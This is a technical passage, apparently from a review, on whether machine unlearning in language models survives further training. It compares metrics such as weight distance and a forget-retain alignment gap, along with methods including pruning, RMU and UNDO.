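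Lee and colleagues found that matching a retrained model's outputs isn't enough for unlearning either. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages. The KL divergence between their outputs fell almost to zero. When both models were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

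The case for measuring change in output probabilities has a gap, because two models with the same outputs can still respond differently to further training.

Scores taken right after unlearning are therefore a poor guide to whether it will last. Pal and colleagues found that unlearning with 5% of a forget set, even chosen at random, can give the same benchmark scores as using the full set if training runs longer, but the model may be less resistant to relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two methods when their accuracy on the forgotten material was almost identical, and models unlearned with one of them consistently regained less of it. The kind of data also matters. In *UNO* (2025), which tested image generators, unlearned models regained less than a retrained one on handwritten digits but more on photographs of faces.

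### Where the weights move

Random noise can move the weights a long way without removing any knowledge, so distance alone can't make forgetting last. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that it depends on which weights move. Further training changes a weight in a linear layer only if the training data activates that weight's input. If a correction changes weights that the forget set uses heavily and the retain set hardly uses, further training on the retain set will tend to leave the correction in place.

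They measure this with the *forget–retain alignment gap*. For a weight W whose input has typical size x_f on the forget set and x_r on the retain set, they define

**forget importance = |W| · x_f / x_r, retain importance = |W| · x_r / x_f,**

with a tiny constant in each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. They list the squared change in every weight and compute its cosine similarity with each list of importances. The gap is the similarity with forget importance minus the similarity with retain importance. Computing it requires running the original model on a few examples from each set, but no further training.

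In the two-weight example, off-target inputs use the first feature heavily and the second very little. Suppose the two original weights were equal in size, and further training on those inputs restores the first weight to its original value but is too short to move the second noticeably. The table adds a third correction, which changes only the first weight.

| Correction | Length | Alignment gap | Share of the flaw that returns |
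|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 0 | 50% |
| about (−0.01, −0.99) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1% |
| (−1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.90 | 100% |

The second and third corrections are almost equally long, but only one lasts through the further training, while the other disappears completely. The one that lasts is also the smallest functional change, so protecting off-target outputs and removing the flaw permanently don't have to conflict. But if the further training included inputs that used the second feature heavily, the flaw would return after that correction too.

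Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested the gap on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters that had unlearned facts about fictional people. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when the model can complete a forgotten answer given less of it. The table shows averages for the smaller model over three sizes of forget set. The increase is also averaged over three kinds of further training.

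| Method | Weight distance | Alignment gap (× 100) | Extraction strength after unlearning | Increase after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | – | 0.064 | 0.008 |
| GradDiff | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.198 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.122 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.124 | 0.079 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.099 | 0.058 |

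Forget-Retain Pruning, the paper's own method, sets weights to zero if they matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. It moved the weights less than Selective Pruning did, and less of the forgotten material returned.

Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with the amount that returned was −0.36 for weight distance and −0.78 for the alignment gap. A negative correlation means that models with higher values regained less. To check that the alignment gap wasn't just favoring Forget-Retain Pruning, the method designed around it, the correlations were recalculated without that method. They were −0.10 for weight distance and −0.74 for the alignment gap.

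The gap seems to separate pruning from the other methods better than it ranks those methods. In the table, RMU has a slightly higher gap than GradDiff or NPO, yet it regained the most, and the pattern is the same in the larger model. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation as strong as −0.74. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the gap gives only a coarse ranking of methods that change nearly every weight.

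Their test with random noise is more convincing evidence against relying on distance. They added noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving its weights about 90% as far as Forget-Retain Pruning did. Accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge hardly changed, from 58.3% to 56.2%, and did not rise after further training. A developer who looked only at distance and how much knowledge returned would have concluded that the removal was lasting, although the model had forgotten almost nothing. The alignment gap was 0.39 for the noise and 9.20 for pruning, on the same scale as in the table.

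These results don't entirely contradict Siddiqui and colleagues, whose best methods moved the weights and also trained the model to stay accurate on the retain set. A correction that barely moves the weights may well be easy to reverse, but moving them a lot is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

### What lies between the two models

A developer can also examine the models on the straight line between the original weights and the corrected ones. Siddiqui and colleagues found no drop in accuracy along this line for SCRUB, whose forgetting was easy to reverse, but a large drop between the original and retrained models. Deliberately creating such a drop did less to make forgetting hard to reverse than increasing the distance between the weights, so they consider distance the more reliable sign.

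In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) found that language models on the line between the original and the unlearned model behaved much like the original for a long way, then changed quickly. They first stopped reproducing the forgotten text word for word, and only later lost the knowledge it contained. A developer who shrinks a correction by interpolating toward the original could therefore restore the knowledge while the model still doesn't reproduce the text. Cheng and Amiri also found that most unlearning methods, with the exception of NPO, produced models with no smooth straight path to a retrained one, even when the two were about equally useful.

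Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, explain why some corrections never get far from the original model. They study training that lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. Let d be a small displacement from the original weights in one direction, and let h_r and h_f be the curvature of the retain and forget losses in that direction. In this one-direction case, each training step changes d to

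**d · [1 − η(1 − α)h_r + ηα·h_f],**

where η is the learning rate and α is the weight on forgetting. Suppose η is 0.1 and α is 0.4. If both curvatures are 1, the factor is 0.98, so the weights drift back toward the original. If only the forget loss is curved, the factor is 1.04, and the displacement grows about 50-fold in 100 steps.

Forgetting is therefore harder when the forget and retain sets depend on the same directions in weight space. Chang and Khanna also prove that, in a small two-layer network, data the model had to memorize is easier to forget, because memorized examples have less in common with one another. But their analysis counts leaving the neighborhood of the original weights as success, even though a model that does so can also lose its other abilities.

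### Closeness to the original and lasting removal

In experiments so far, making removal last has usually weakened the model's other abilities. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, RMU left general knowledge almost unchanged, at 78.2% against 78.8% for the comparison model, but accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 47.9% to 55.2% after further training. Forget-Retain Pruning reduced that accuracy to 42.9%, and it stayed low after further training, at 41.7%, but general knowledge fell to 66.8%.

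The developer can choose how much utility to give up for lower extraction strength. In one test on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues varied the share of feed-forward weights they pruned. Pruning 0.5% left a utility score of 0.54, close to the retrained model's 0.59, but extraction strength was 0.22 after further training. Pruning 3% reduced extraction strength to 0.10 and utility to 0.41.

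Lee and colleagues pay mostly in computation instead. Their method, UNDO, first suppresses the unwanted ability, then damages the weights by setting them to

**(1 − α) · suppressed weights + αβ · random noise,**

and finally trains the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. The imitation restores the wanted behavior, while the damage makes the unwanted ability harder to recover. A larger α removes more but takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Those results come from small language and arithmetic models. For a large model, 60% of the cost of retraining would still be far too much for most corrections.

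How much effort a developer should put into removing a flaw, rather than hiding it, depends on who will train the model next. In tests on one language model, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that reversing the forgetting required updating the weights, not just changing the prompt or using similar methods. A company that keeps its weights private and never trains the model again may therefore be content to hide a flaw. Once a company publishes the weights, it loses control over later training.

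Even private models usually go through more training, and the next update could unintentionally undo a correction for sycophancy. Staying close to the original model is still valuable on off-target inputs, but on target inputs the developer should repeat the behavioral tests after every later round of training.
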